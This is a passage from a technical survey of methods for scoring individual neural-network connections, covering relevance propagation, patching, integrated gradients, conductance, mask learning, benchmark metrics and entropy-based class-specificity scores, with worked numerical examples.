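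In a ReLU network, this simple rule gives a unit the score a_i · ∂y/∂a_i, its activation times the gradient of the class logit y. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) notes that the equality also holds with max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several activations. An active ReLU unit's activation equals its input sum, so R_j / z_j is ∂y/∂z_j. The relevance of a connection is then w_ji a_i · ∂y/∂z_j, which is its gradient times weight. In these networks, the two methods therefore give every connection the same score, though their derivations differ.

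Gradient times weight and relevance propagation give different scores with other activation functions, such as tanh. A tanh unit with an input sum of 3 has an output of 0.995, close to its maximum of 1, and a slope of only 0.01. Gradient times weight multiplies each incoming message by that slope, while relevance propagation multiplies it by 0.995 / 3, or 0.33. Relevance propagation therefore still assigns relevance to connections into a saturated tanh unit.

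### Biases and small input sums

If a unit has a bias, its connections do not receive all of its relevance. Bach and colleagues give the connections' total as R_j (1 − b_j / z_j). In the small "boat" network, the bias absorbs a fifth of the relevance.

A second problem is that scores can become very large when positive and negative messages nearly cancel. Suppose a class unit receives messages of 3 and −2.99, so its logit is 0.01. If we start with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, the two connections score 300 and −299. Starting from the logit avoids this in a ReLU network, because R_j shrinks along with z_j. But many variants of the method use other starting values.

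Bach and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, the epsilon rule, adds a small constant to z_j, with the same sign as z_j, before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the scores in the example shrink to 27.3 and −27.2. They add up to only 0.09, because the constant has absorbed the other 0.91. A very large constant would absorb all the relevance.

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative messages separately. It divides α times the relevance among the positive messages and subtracts α − 1 times the relevance among the negative ones. With α = 2, the positive messages total 2 times the relevance and the negative ones −1 times, however close the logit is to zero. With α = 1, known as the z⁺ rule, the positive messages get all the relevance. The z⁺ scores are stable, but they no longer show which connections count against a class.

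The network with two interchangeable hidden units, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), is an extreme case of absorption by a bias. When h1 = h2 = 1, the whole output is attributed to the output bias and both connections score 0, as with gradient times weight, and neither remedy changes this.

Bach and colleagues mention redistributing a bias's relevance among the units below. Dividing it evenly happens to give a sensible result here. The ReLU unit receives the full relevance of 1. Its incoming messages are −1 and −1 and its input sum is −1, so each connection gets 1 and the unit's own bias gets −1. Splitting that −1 evenly leaves each connection with 0.5. However, if a third unit were connected to the ReLU unit with a weight of 0, that useless connection would score −0.33 and the other two would score 0.67 each.

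DeepLIFT, the method for which Shrikumar and colleagues devised the test case, solves the problem in a more principled way. It explains the difference between the current output and the output on a reference input, and, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* points out, biases cancel in the subtraction. If both hidden units are 0 at the reference, the ReLU unit's input sum falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at the current input, and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the ratio of these changes, 0.5, instead of the slope, which is 0. Each connection changes the input sum by −1, so its score is −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5. The scores are equal and add up to 1, but they depend on the choice of reference.

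### Do the scores depend on the class?

In 2018 Gu, Yang and Tresp, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, objected that relevance propagation gives almost the same explanation for every class. They tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet), computing heatmaps for each image's three most probable classes and for ten classes chosen at random from the top 100. The heatmaps were almost identical. On photographs containing both zebras and elephants, the heatmap for "zebra" highlighted the elephants too.

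Gu and colleagues blame the ReLU units and the max-pooling layers. Inactive units receive no relevance for any class, and neither do activations that max-pooling discards. But this only determines which units can receive relevance, not how much each one gets. In the network above, A and B get different amounts for "boat" and "car", although both units are active for both classes.

Sixt and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on the propagation rule. Gu and colleagues used the z⁺ rule in every layer after the first, so no unit could pass back a negative share. Repeated mixing with only positive shares evens out differences. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left, and another with all of it on the right. After one layer, the left unit holds 60%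 of the first class's relevance and 40% of the second's. These shares become 52% and 48% after two layers, and 50.4% and 49.6% after three. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of such non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. In that limit, the class can change the overall scale of the relevance but not its distribution.

Negative shares can prevent this convergence. With shares of 150% and −50%, as in the network with units A and B, the difference between the two classes doubles at each layer instead of shrinking to a fifth. In tests on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, relevance converged under the z⁺ rule and under the alpha-beta rule with α = 2. On ResNet-50, it still converged considerably with α = 5. Relevance did not converge under DeepLIFT, and it cannot under the simple rule, because that rule equals gradient times activation.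 The objection therefore applies much more to the stabilised rules, which give cleaner heatmaps, than to the simple rule. It also applies mainly to connections far from the output, because relevance passes through few layers before it reaches connections near the output.

### Contrasting one class with the others

Gu and colleagues respond by subtracting a second explanation for everything other than the target class. One version spreads the target's logit evenly over all other classes and propagates it back. The other reverses the sign of the weights into the target's class unit. Both keep only the positive differences.

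The last column of the table above gives each connection's contrastive score. The connection from the second input to B has the second-highest relevance for "boat", 3, but scores −1.5 because it supports "car" even more. The connection from the first input to B counts against both classes, but more against "car", so it favors "boat" over "car". With the simple rule, subtracting the scores for "car" from those for "boat" is the same as explaining the difference between the two logits.

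Contrasting classes improved the selection of important pixels more in AlexNet than in VGG16. Gu and colleagues covered a 9 × 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel with average values and recorded how far the activation of the correct class fell. In AlexNet the drop was 0.162 for ordinary relevance propagation and 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. In VGG16 the corresponding drops were 0.371, 0.384 and 0.391. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that does not contrast classes, produced a larger drop of 0.448 in VGG16. However, this is a weak test of class specificity, because the most prominent object in the picture usually belongs to the correct class.

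Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, used a harder test and a different contrast. They argue that penalizing all the other classes equally is arbitrary, since most of them are not in the image. Their method starts with the gradient of the target's probability, which is p_t (1 − p_t) for the target and −p_t p_n for every other class n. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, an equal penalty starts from 2, −1 and −1, while theirs starts from 0.22, −0.16 and −0.06, so the strongest competitor receives most of the penalty.

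The researchers covered the highest-scoring patch for the second most probable class instead of the correct class. Their method lowered that class's probability more than any other method they tested, at every patch size. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary relevance propagation made the class more probable, which suggests that the patch belonged to the main object. Their method did poorly when the target object filled the whole image or was only a minor part of it.

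Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found a similar benefit when they reproduced a 2022 method by Wang and Wang that weights competing classes by their probabilities. They used bird photographs for which a VGG-16 network gave the second class a probability above 0.1. The second class held an average of 0.288 of the top two classes' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that a heatmap marked as supporting the second class raised its share to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method) and to 0.759 with the contrastive version. Subtracting the unweighted average over all other classes made almost no visible difference to the heatmaps.

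These results make a good case for comparing a class with its likely competitors, but they all come from tests of heatmaps. Comparing classes also cannot recover information that a propagation rule has already lost. If the relevance for two classes is nearly identical by the time it reaches an early layer, comparing them leaves only a small difference on the connections there.

### RelP and relevance in transformers

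Relevance propagation needs extra rules for transformers, which multiply signals together and rescale them. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats several quantities as constants during the backward pass: the scaling factor of each normalisation layer, the factor by which an activation function shrinks its input, and the attention weights, which determine how much a head takes from each position. This changes how credit is calculated but not the model's output. Because the attention weights are treated as constants, a signal gets no credit for directing a head's attention to a particular word.

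Many MLP blocks also multiply two signals that depend on the same input. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, but activation times gradient assigns 12 to each, for a total of 24. The half rule divides the gradient by 2 at each such multiplication, which restores the correct total.

RelP uses the resulting coefficients to estimate what would happen if a component's signal were replaced with its signal from another prompt. It multiplies the change in the signal by the relevance coefficient, whereas the usual shortcut multiplies it by the gradient. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with actual replacements on 100 pairs of prompts that require a model to name the person who receives an object. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the gradient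 and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Users of RelP have to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, extend RelP to edges between individual neurons, the hidden units of MLP blocks. For a source neuron s and a target neuron t with activations a_s and a_t, the edge score is

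E_s→t = a_s · ∂a_t / ∂a_s

where the derivative follows the modified backward rules. This measures how much of the target's activation comes from the source. To relate it to the output, they define attribution flow:

flow_s→t = (E_s→t / a_t) · R_t

Here R_t is the relevance of the target neuron to the model's output. If a source accounts for 1 of a target's activation of 4, and the target has a relevance of 2, the flow is 0.5. Like the rule of Bach and colleagues, the formula multiplies the source's share of the activation by the relevance of the receiving unit. Such an edge is much finer than a link between attention heads, but it still isn't a single weight. The signal passes through the residual stream, so it depends on all the weights by which the source writes to the stream and the target reads from it.

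Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the quantity to explain is the logit of the correct verb form ("have") minus that of the incorrect one ("has"). Each of the four sentence types had 300 pairs of sentences for computing scores and 40 for testing. To keep the number of edges manageable, they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 candidate edges per example. They kept the edges with the largest flows and dropped any neuron left with no incoming edges or no outgoing edges.

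Two measures judge the resulting circuit, both based on setting neurons to their average activations. Let m be the average logit difference. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

Completeness is the same fraction, measured with the circuit disabled and the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, since the rest of the model should be unable to do the task alone.

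RelP reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges and beat integrated gradients with ten steps on both faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues give no number for completeness, which they plot as a curve and describe only as "high", meaning good. They also call 100,000 edges 10% of the candidates, although it would be 20% of 500,000. Either way, the circuit is far too large to inspect edge by edge.

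The best version of RelP blocks gradients that pass through MLP blocks between the two neurons, so that an edge gets credit only for its direct effect. RelP did worse without this blocking. Arora and colleagues describe the blocking only for RelP, so it may account for some of RelP's advantage over integrated gradients. Their faithfulness test also measures individual edges less directly than its name suggests, because it changes the activations of excluded neurons. An edge therefore affects the result only by helping to keep a neuron in the circuit.

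RelP loses its advantage over plain gradients on edges between whole components. Arora and colleagues also ran it on Llama 3.1 in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes. RelP's average error across five tasks was 0.08, the same as that of the gradient shortcut used by Syed and colleagues. The two versions of integrated gradients had errors of 0.10 and 0.16.

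The choice of output matters as much here as in image classifiers. For a case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues explained the sum of the five highest logits instead of a difference between logits, so a neuron that raises all five equally would get a high score. A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), still selects neurons by this sum, but then calculates each neuron's contribution to each of the top logits separately. It can therefore distinguish neurons that favour one answer from neurons that raise them all.

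## Scoring a connection by removing or replacing it

Gradient scores and relevance scores both come from a single undisturbed run of the network. The most direct alternative is to change a connection, run the network again and compare the outputs. With R again standing for the quantity to explain, the score is

effect = R(original network) − R(network with the connection changed)

This measurement accounts for any units that the change switches on or off. In the small "boat" network, it gives the connection of weight 1.5 its true effect of 5, whereas gradient times weight gives 6. However, it takes more computation because every connection needs its own run. *MIB* (2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, notes that exact measurements of this kind become intractable as models grow.

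The result also depends on what takes the place of the missing signal and on which other connections remain intact.

### Zero, the mean, or another input

Ablation removes a connection, usually by setting its weight or signal to zero. Patching replaces the signal with the one the same connection or edge carries on another input. Mean ablation replaces it with the average signal over a dataset. *MIB* also tests "optimal ablation", which uses a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible.

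Suppose a connection has a weight of 2, and its source unit has an activation of 5 on the photograph in question, 4.5 on average, and 1 on a second photograph. The receiving unit stays active throughout and passes its input sum unchanged to the "boat" logit.

| Replacement | New message (originally 10) | Drop in the logit | What the drop reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | Having a signal at all |
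| Mean | 9 | 1 | How this photograph differs from the average |
| Second photograph | 2 | 8 | How this photograph differs from the second one |

The drops measured by zero ablation, mean ablation and patching are all correct, even when they differ. If the source unit's activation is nearly the same on every input, the connection works much like a bias. Zero ablation then gives it a large score, while mean ablation and patching give it almost none. If the unit's activation is never zero in normal use, part of the effect of zero ablation comes from putting the network into an unfamiliar state.

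Patching has an advantage for questions about classes because a well-chosen second input cancels whatever the two inputs share. Studies of subject-verb agreement pair a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars" with "The secretary near the cars". An edge that carries the same signal in both sentences scores 0, even if removing it would badly hurt the model's performance, but an edge that carries the number of the subject can score highly. The second input thus plays a role similar to that of the competing class in a difference between two logits.

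### Dividing the credit between two connections

In the network with two interchangeable hidden units, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) with h1 = h2 = 1, each single removal scores 0 and the joint removal scores 1. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide this joint effect between the connections. Start with every connection removed, restore them one at a time, and record how much each one raises the output. A connection's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Here there are two orders. Whichever connection comes first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. In general, for n connections,

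φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where S runs over all sets of the other connections, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the output with only the connections in S intact. The values add up to the total effect, and a connection that never changes the output gets 0. The cost rules out exact Shapley values for real networks, since 20 connections already have more than a million subsets.

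Integrated gradients also gives this answer. It moves the signals gradually from a baseline to their actual values, averages the gradient with respect to each signal along the way, and multiplies that average by the signal's total change. With a baseline of zero, h1 = h2 = t as t rises from 0 to 1. The output is 2t until t reaches 0.5 and stays at 1 after that. The gradient with respect to each signal is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Each signal changes by 1, so each connection scores 0.5.

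The two methods agree here because the connections are symmetric. If h2 is only 0.5, they no longer do:

| Connection | Single removal | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| From h1 = 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| From h2 = 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Both divisions add up to 1, and nothing in the network favours one over the other. The scores also depend on the baseline. If it is h1 = h2 = 0.5, where y is already 1, the original pair of connections scores 0 under either method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that divide an output among input features, concludes that they all depend on such assumptions. It recommends that anyone publishing attributions state the baseline, the path and the quantity being divided, and this advice applies equally to connections.

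### Redundancy and compensation

Removing a single connection understates its importance whenever another part of the network makes up for the loss. The two-unit network is a case of redundancy, where a second connection already carries the same evidence. Compensation occurs when a later part of the network changes its output in response to the removal. Suppose a connection adds 4 to a logit, and a later unit that receives the same signal subtracts 2. Removing the connection also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2.

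Attention heads in transformers can compensate when a position is suppressed, because a softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to 1. If two words carry the same information and each receives half the attention, suppressing one gives its share to the other, and the head's output does not change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair and presents experiments to confirm that it happens in language models. Its method, GIM, makes the softmax less sharp during the backward pass to approximate the effect of suppressing several positions together.

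Testing connections in groups would reveal redundancy directly, but there are too many groups to test. A model with 10,000 edges has about 50 million pairs, and some effects appear only when three or more edges are removed. Most circuit studies therefore score edges individually and then check the selected set as a whole.

### Weights that matter to every output

Removal can also give a connection a very high score for a class with which it has no special link. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They set a single weight to zero and compared the damage with that from removing the 7,000 largest other weights. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

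| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Without the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211.11 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |

The super weight is in an early MLP block, where it multiplies an activation that is already large. The product is so large that it dominates the receiving unit's input sum. The residual stream carries this "super activation" to later layers, at the same position and with the same size regardless of the prompt. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the super activation, average accuracy recovered to about 50%. The super activation therefore accounts for less than half of the lost accuracy.

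Removing the super weight makes the model give very common tokens more probability. Over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold, and that of a comma about tenfold. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight removed, the top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Zero ablation would therefore give this weight a very high score for "cold", but probably also for most other meaningful words. Patching should give it a much lower score, because the super activation hardly varies, so replacing it with its value from another prompt would change very little.

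Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). In five models, they removed the weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed, with perplexity in OLMo-1B rising from 13 to almost 48,000. In the other five, they removed the largest weights from the same type of layer, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon is not universal, but the second test shows only that weight size is a poor way to find super weights. Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in the activations, which Subramanian and colleagues did not do in those five models.

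They checked whether the spikes depend on the input by testing 1,000 passages of text, and the same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes every time. They also found that a vital weight is not necessarily a good one to edit. Training only the 100 largest weights reduced OLMo-1B's accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions from 61% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. In a single run, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

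A connection's score also depends on which output is measured. Removing OLMo-7B's super weights raised perplexity more than 4,000-fold but lowered accuracy on the science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer write sensible text may still rank four given answers fairly well.

### Edge attribution patching

Patching every edge in turn requires a separate run for each one. Syed and colleagues estimate all the effects together with edge attribution patching, which needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts:

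1. Run the model on the original prompt, and record the signal e_clean on every edge and the output measure R, such as the difference between two logits.
2. Run it on the second prompt and record the signals e_corr ("corr" stands for "corrupted").
3. Run a backward pass from R on the original prompt to get the gradient of R with respect to each edge's signal.
4. Multiply the change in each signal by its gradient, and add up the products.

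In symbols, the estimated change in R is

Δ_e = (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂R/∂e_clean

An edge between components carries a vector, so the dot stands for a sum over the vector's entries. Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0, 3) on the second, and the gradient is (1.5, −0.5). The signal changes by (−2, 2), so the estimate is −2 × 1.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = −4, which means that patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 4. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts, rank the edges by absolute value, and keep the top ones as the circuit.

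For a single connection with zero as the replacement, the change in the signal is −w_ji a_i, and the formula becomes gradient times weight with a minus sign. The estimate therefore has the same weakness, because it applies the gradient at the original signal to the whole change. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as those effects.

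The rankings were better than these figures suggest. On two of three tasks, edge attribution patching was more accurate than ACDC, a slower method that patches edges one at a time, at recovering circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Syed and colleagues point out that those circuits are an imperfect standard. They also got better results by removing the lowest-ranked edges first and running ACDC on the rest, which combines a fast first selection with exact measurements.

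The estimate fails completely where the gradient is zero. This happens for every edge if R is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is 0 before any patching and can't be negative, so it starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero.

Saturated units cause the same problem locally. For example, a single hidden unit with y = 1 − ReLU(1 − h) might have h = 2 on the original input and h = 0 on the other. Patching lowers y from 1 to 0, but the estimate is 0 because the ReLU is inactive at h = 2 and the gradient there is zero.

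### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients corrects this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the last example, the gradient is 1 as h rises from 0 to 1, and 0 as h rises from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, 1.

For edges inside a model, researchers move the input from x⁰ (the second prompt) to x¹ (the original) in K equal steps. Words can't be blended, so they interpolate the vectors that represent them. At each step they compute the gradient of R with respect to the edge's signal a, then average the gradients and multiply by the total change in the signal:

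IG(a) = (a(x¹) − a(x⁰)) · (1/K) Σ_k ∂R/∂a at step k

This calculation gives each step equal weight, although the signal may barely move in some steps and change a great deal in others. Conductance, a score from 2019, multiplies each gradient by the change in the signal during that particular step:

Cond(a) = Σ_k (∂R/∂a at step k) · (a at step k+1 − a at step k)

As the steps shrink, this becomes the integral of ∂R/∂a with respect to the signal itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) proves that this difference can affect the ranking. A method has what the paper calls additive order preservation if, whenever an output is a sum of separate branches, the branch with the larger effect when patched gets the larger score, ignoring signs. Conductance has this property, but integrated gradients does not.

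When the output is a sum of branches, its gradient with respect to one branch's signal depends only on that branch. Conductance integrates this gradient over the change in that signal, so it equals the total change in the branch's output, which is also what patching measures.

A network with two branches provides a counterexample for integrated gradients. Let its input x go from 0 to 1. The first branch carries the signal y = x² and contributes y² to the output. The second carries y = x and contributes 0.8y.

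| Branch | Effect of patching | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x², contributes y² | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| y = x, contributes 0.8y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the first branch, the gradient with respect to the signal y is 2y = 2x². Its average over x is 2/3, and the signal changes by 1, so integrated gradients gives 0.67 and ranks the branches in the wrong order. It weights all values of x equally, which gives too little weight to the end, where the signal changes fastest and the gradient is largest. Conductance integrates 2y over y from 0 to 1, which gives 1.

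The theorem applies to the exact integral. With only four steps, the formula above gives the first branch a conductance of 0.67, and the order is wrong again. With ten steps it gives 0.87. Wu and colleagues used 150 or 200 steps, depending on the model.

In real models the advantage is smaller. Wu and colleagues found that circuits chosen by conductance overlapped more across resampled prompts but were not consistently more faithful. In GPT-2 XL, conductance did better on nearly all types of subject-verb agreement sentences, while results on two other tasks were inconclusive. They explain that the scores describe a path on which all signals change together, whereas testing a circuit holds the excluded edges at their replacement values. The theorem also does not cover redundancy, because it assumes that the branches add up. In the two-unit network, where the branches pass through a shared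 ReLU unit, conductance gives each connection 0.5 although patching either one alone has no effect.

### Learning which components to keep

Mask learning searches directly for a good set of components. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its own signal it keeps, with the rest coming from the replacement. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together to keep the output close to the desired one while leaving few components intact. Concrete Ticket Search, the pruning method described earlier, does this with individual weights.

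The usual methods need a penalty to keep the set small, and tuning it is difficult. Each size of circuit also requires a new mask. In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, removed both requirements by training for all sizes at once. Every component has a score, which starts at 0. Each training step draws a random budget k, between 1 and one less than the number of components, along with a pair of inputs. The mask value of component i is

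α_i = σ(s_i + c_k)

where s_i is its score, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and c_k is a shared constant chosen to make the mask values add up to k. The model then runs with each component's signal set to α_i times its own value plus (1 − α_i) times the value from the second input. A backward pass shows how to change the scores to improve the output.

This is a soft selection of the top k, because low-scoring components keep a little of their signal. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. After training, only the order of the scores matters. A larger budget raises every mask value but leaves the order unchanged, so each smaller circuit is contained in every larger one.

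The method is closely related to integrated gradients. With plain gradient descent, its expected scores after the first step are a weighted form of integrated gradients, minus their average over all components. Later steps calculate gradients while the other components are partly replaced, so the scores can reflect interactions between components.

For example, if we add a useless third unit to the two-unit network, use zero as the replacement and set a budget of 1, each mask value starts at 1/3 and y is 2/3. Keeping more of either useful signal raises y, so the mask values of the two useful connections rise together and that of the useless one falls. The final ranking ties the two useful connections for first place. Unlike a Shapley value, the ranking does not measure how much of the output each connection accounts for.

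### What the benchmark rewards

Matryoshka Attribution leads the official edge ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It builds circuits of increasing size from each method's top-ranked edges and replaces the signals on all other edges with signals from a second prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that it still recovers. The score, called the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

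Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits produce a much larger logit difference in favor of the correct answer than the full model does. This is possible because some components reduce that difference. If two components add 6 and 4 to the logit difference and a third subtracts 8, the full model's difference is 2. A circuit of the first two has a difference of 10 and a faithfulness of 5. The third component has the largest effect on the decision, but a method gets the best score by adding it last.

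*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore recommends this measure for finding circuits that make a model perform well. It describes the benchmark's second measure, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, as more suitable for explaining everything a model does on a task. The best score on that measure is 0, and the circuit with a faithfulness of 5 would have a large error. The errors of 0.08 to 0.16 given earlier for RelP and the gradient methods use this second measure, so they can't be compared with 5.6.

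Arora and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in the measure on which their method ranks first. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. The area also uses a linear scale for circuit size, so half of its width comes from circuits with more than half of the components. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from that half, because the circuit eventually includes every component.

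They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often the circuit favours the correct token and gives much more weight to small circuits. Their standard version scored better than integrated gradients for some types of component and slightly worse for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training put it ahead of integrated gradients on compactness but lowered its score on the official measure. The large lead in the official ranking is thus good evidence that the method finds components that favour the correct answer, but weaker evidence that it identifies the smallest sufficient set.

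### A theorem about complete and linear attributions

Much of the appeal of integrated gradients and Shapley values is that they are complete and linear. An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods can fail to reveal how a model behaves near a given input.

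Two models with one input feature show why. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs change from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet near x = 1, a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B.

The theorem generalises this example to any two ways the output might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling. It assumes that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to vary freely between the neighbourhood and those values, as neural networks usually are. Under these assumptions, no test that uses only a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better results than random guessing in telling the two responses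 apart, because for any such response and any score, some model in the class has both.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained on tables of data and on images. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did about as well as random guessing at predicting whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output. Plain gradients could do better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

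The theorem's implications for connection scores are less clear. It can apply if we treat each connection's multiplier as a feature that is 1 when the connection is intact and 0 when it is removed. But the theorem concerns small changes near 1, while removal takes the multiplier all the way to the baseline. In models A and B, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of setting the feature to 0. With several connections, completeness no longer guarantees that a score equals the effect of removal, as the scores of 0.5 in the two-unit network show. The theorem also requires a rich class of models, and it doesn't establish that a network's output is flexible enough, as a function of its own multipliers, to meet that requirement.

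Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning and the method is neither complete nor linear. A method that is exempt from the theorem can still be unreliable. Plain gradients are also exempt, and they did badly on images.

Their second argument is stronger. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then either querying the model repeatedly or using a method that optimises for the task directly. Mask learning optimises directly, but only for the task in its loss function. Suppose a ranking of connections is trained to preserve the preference for "have" over "has" when other signals come from a second prompt. That ranking may not predict the effect of setting one of those connections to zero.

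## Using entropy to measure how specific a connection is to a class

A connection can have a large effect on one class because it has a large effect on every class, as the super weight in Llama-7B probably does. Anyone who wants to change how a network treats a single class needs a connection that matters a lot to that class and little to the others. In 2025, Hakemi and colleagues combined both requirements in a score that multiplies a connection's signals and gradients for the chosen class by a ratio of two entropies. They use this score in the last layer to choose the one weight they edit to remove a class. The arguments for the entropy ratio have gaps, and in that layer the ratio depends heavily on where the network makes mistakes.

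### Computing the score

To score the connection from unit i to unit j, run the network on a set of labelled examples and add up two quantities for each class c:

A_c = Σ a_i over the examples of class c

G_c = Σ |∂L/∂w_ji| over the examples of class c

The activation sum A_c shows how strongly the connection's source unit responds to the class. The gradient sum G_c shows how sensitive the loss on that class is to the connection's weight. Dividing the activation sums by their total turns them into shares, whose entropy is H(A). The gradient sums give H(G) in the same way. The class association score is the ratio

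H(G) / H(A)

A connection has one such ratio, whatever the class. It is high when the activations come from few classes while the gradients come from many. The specific class association score multiplies this ratio by the two sums for the class in question:

S_c = [H(G) / H(A)] · G_c · A_c

In a three-class example, connections X and Y have the same gradient sums and the same total activation, but X's activation comes mostly from class 1:

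| | Connection X | Connection Y |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sums | 8, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Gradient sums | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Activation entropy | 0.639 | 1.089 |
| Gradient entropy | 1.040 | 1.040 |
| Class association score | 1.63 | 0.95 |
| Specific score for class 1 | 26.0 | 7.6 |
| Specific score for class 2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Without the entropy ratio, the scores for class 1 would be 16 and 8. With the ratio, X's score is 3.4 times the other score instead of twice.

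Hakemi and colleagues write the entropy of the sums without stating how to normalise them. Dividing each sum by the total is the obvious choice, but the sums also grow with the number of examples in each class. If class 1 has three times as many examples as each of the other two, a unit that responds equally to everything has activation shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its entropy is 0.95 instead of the 1.10 that equal shares would give, so it looks slightly specific to class 1. Using the average for each class instead of the sum would avoid this.

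Their formula also leaves unclear which unit's activation to use. The connection runs from unit i in one layer to unit j in the next, but the activation has the index j and the number of the earlier layer, which together match neither unit. The source unit is more plausible because their proof concerns the information in source units. Also, the receiving units in the last layer output class logits, which can be negative, so their sums would not always form valid shares. The calculations below therefore use the source unit.

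### From information to contribution

Part (a) of their Theorem 1 justifies dividing by the activation entropy. According to the theorem, if two connections receive high activations on the same number of examples, the one whose examples come from more classes contributes less to telling the classes apart.

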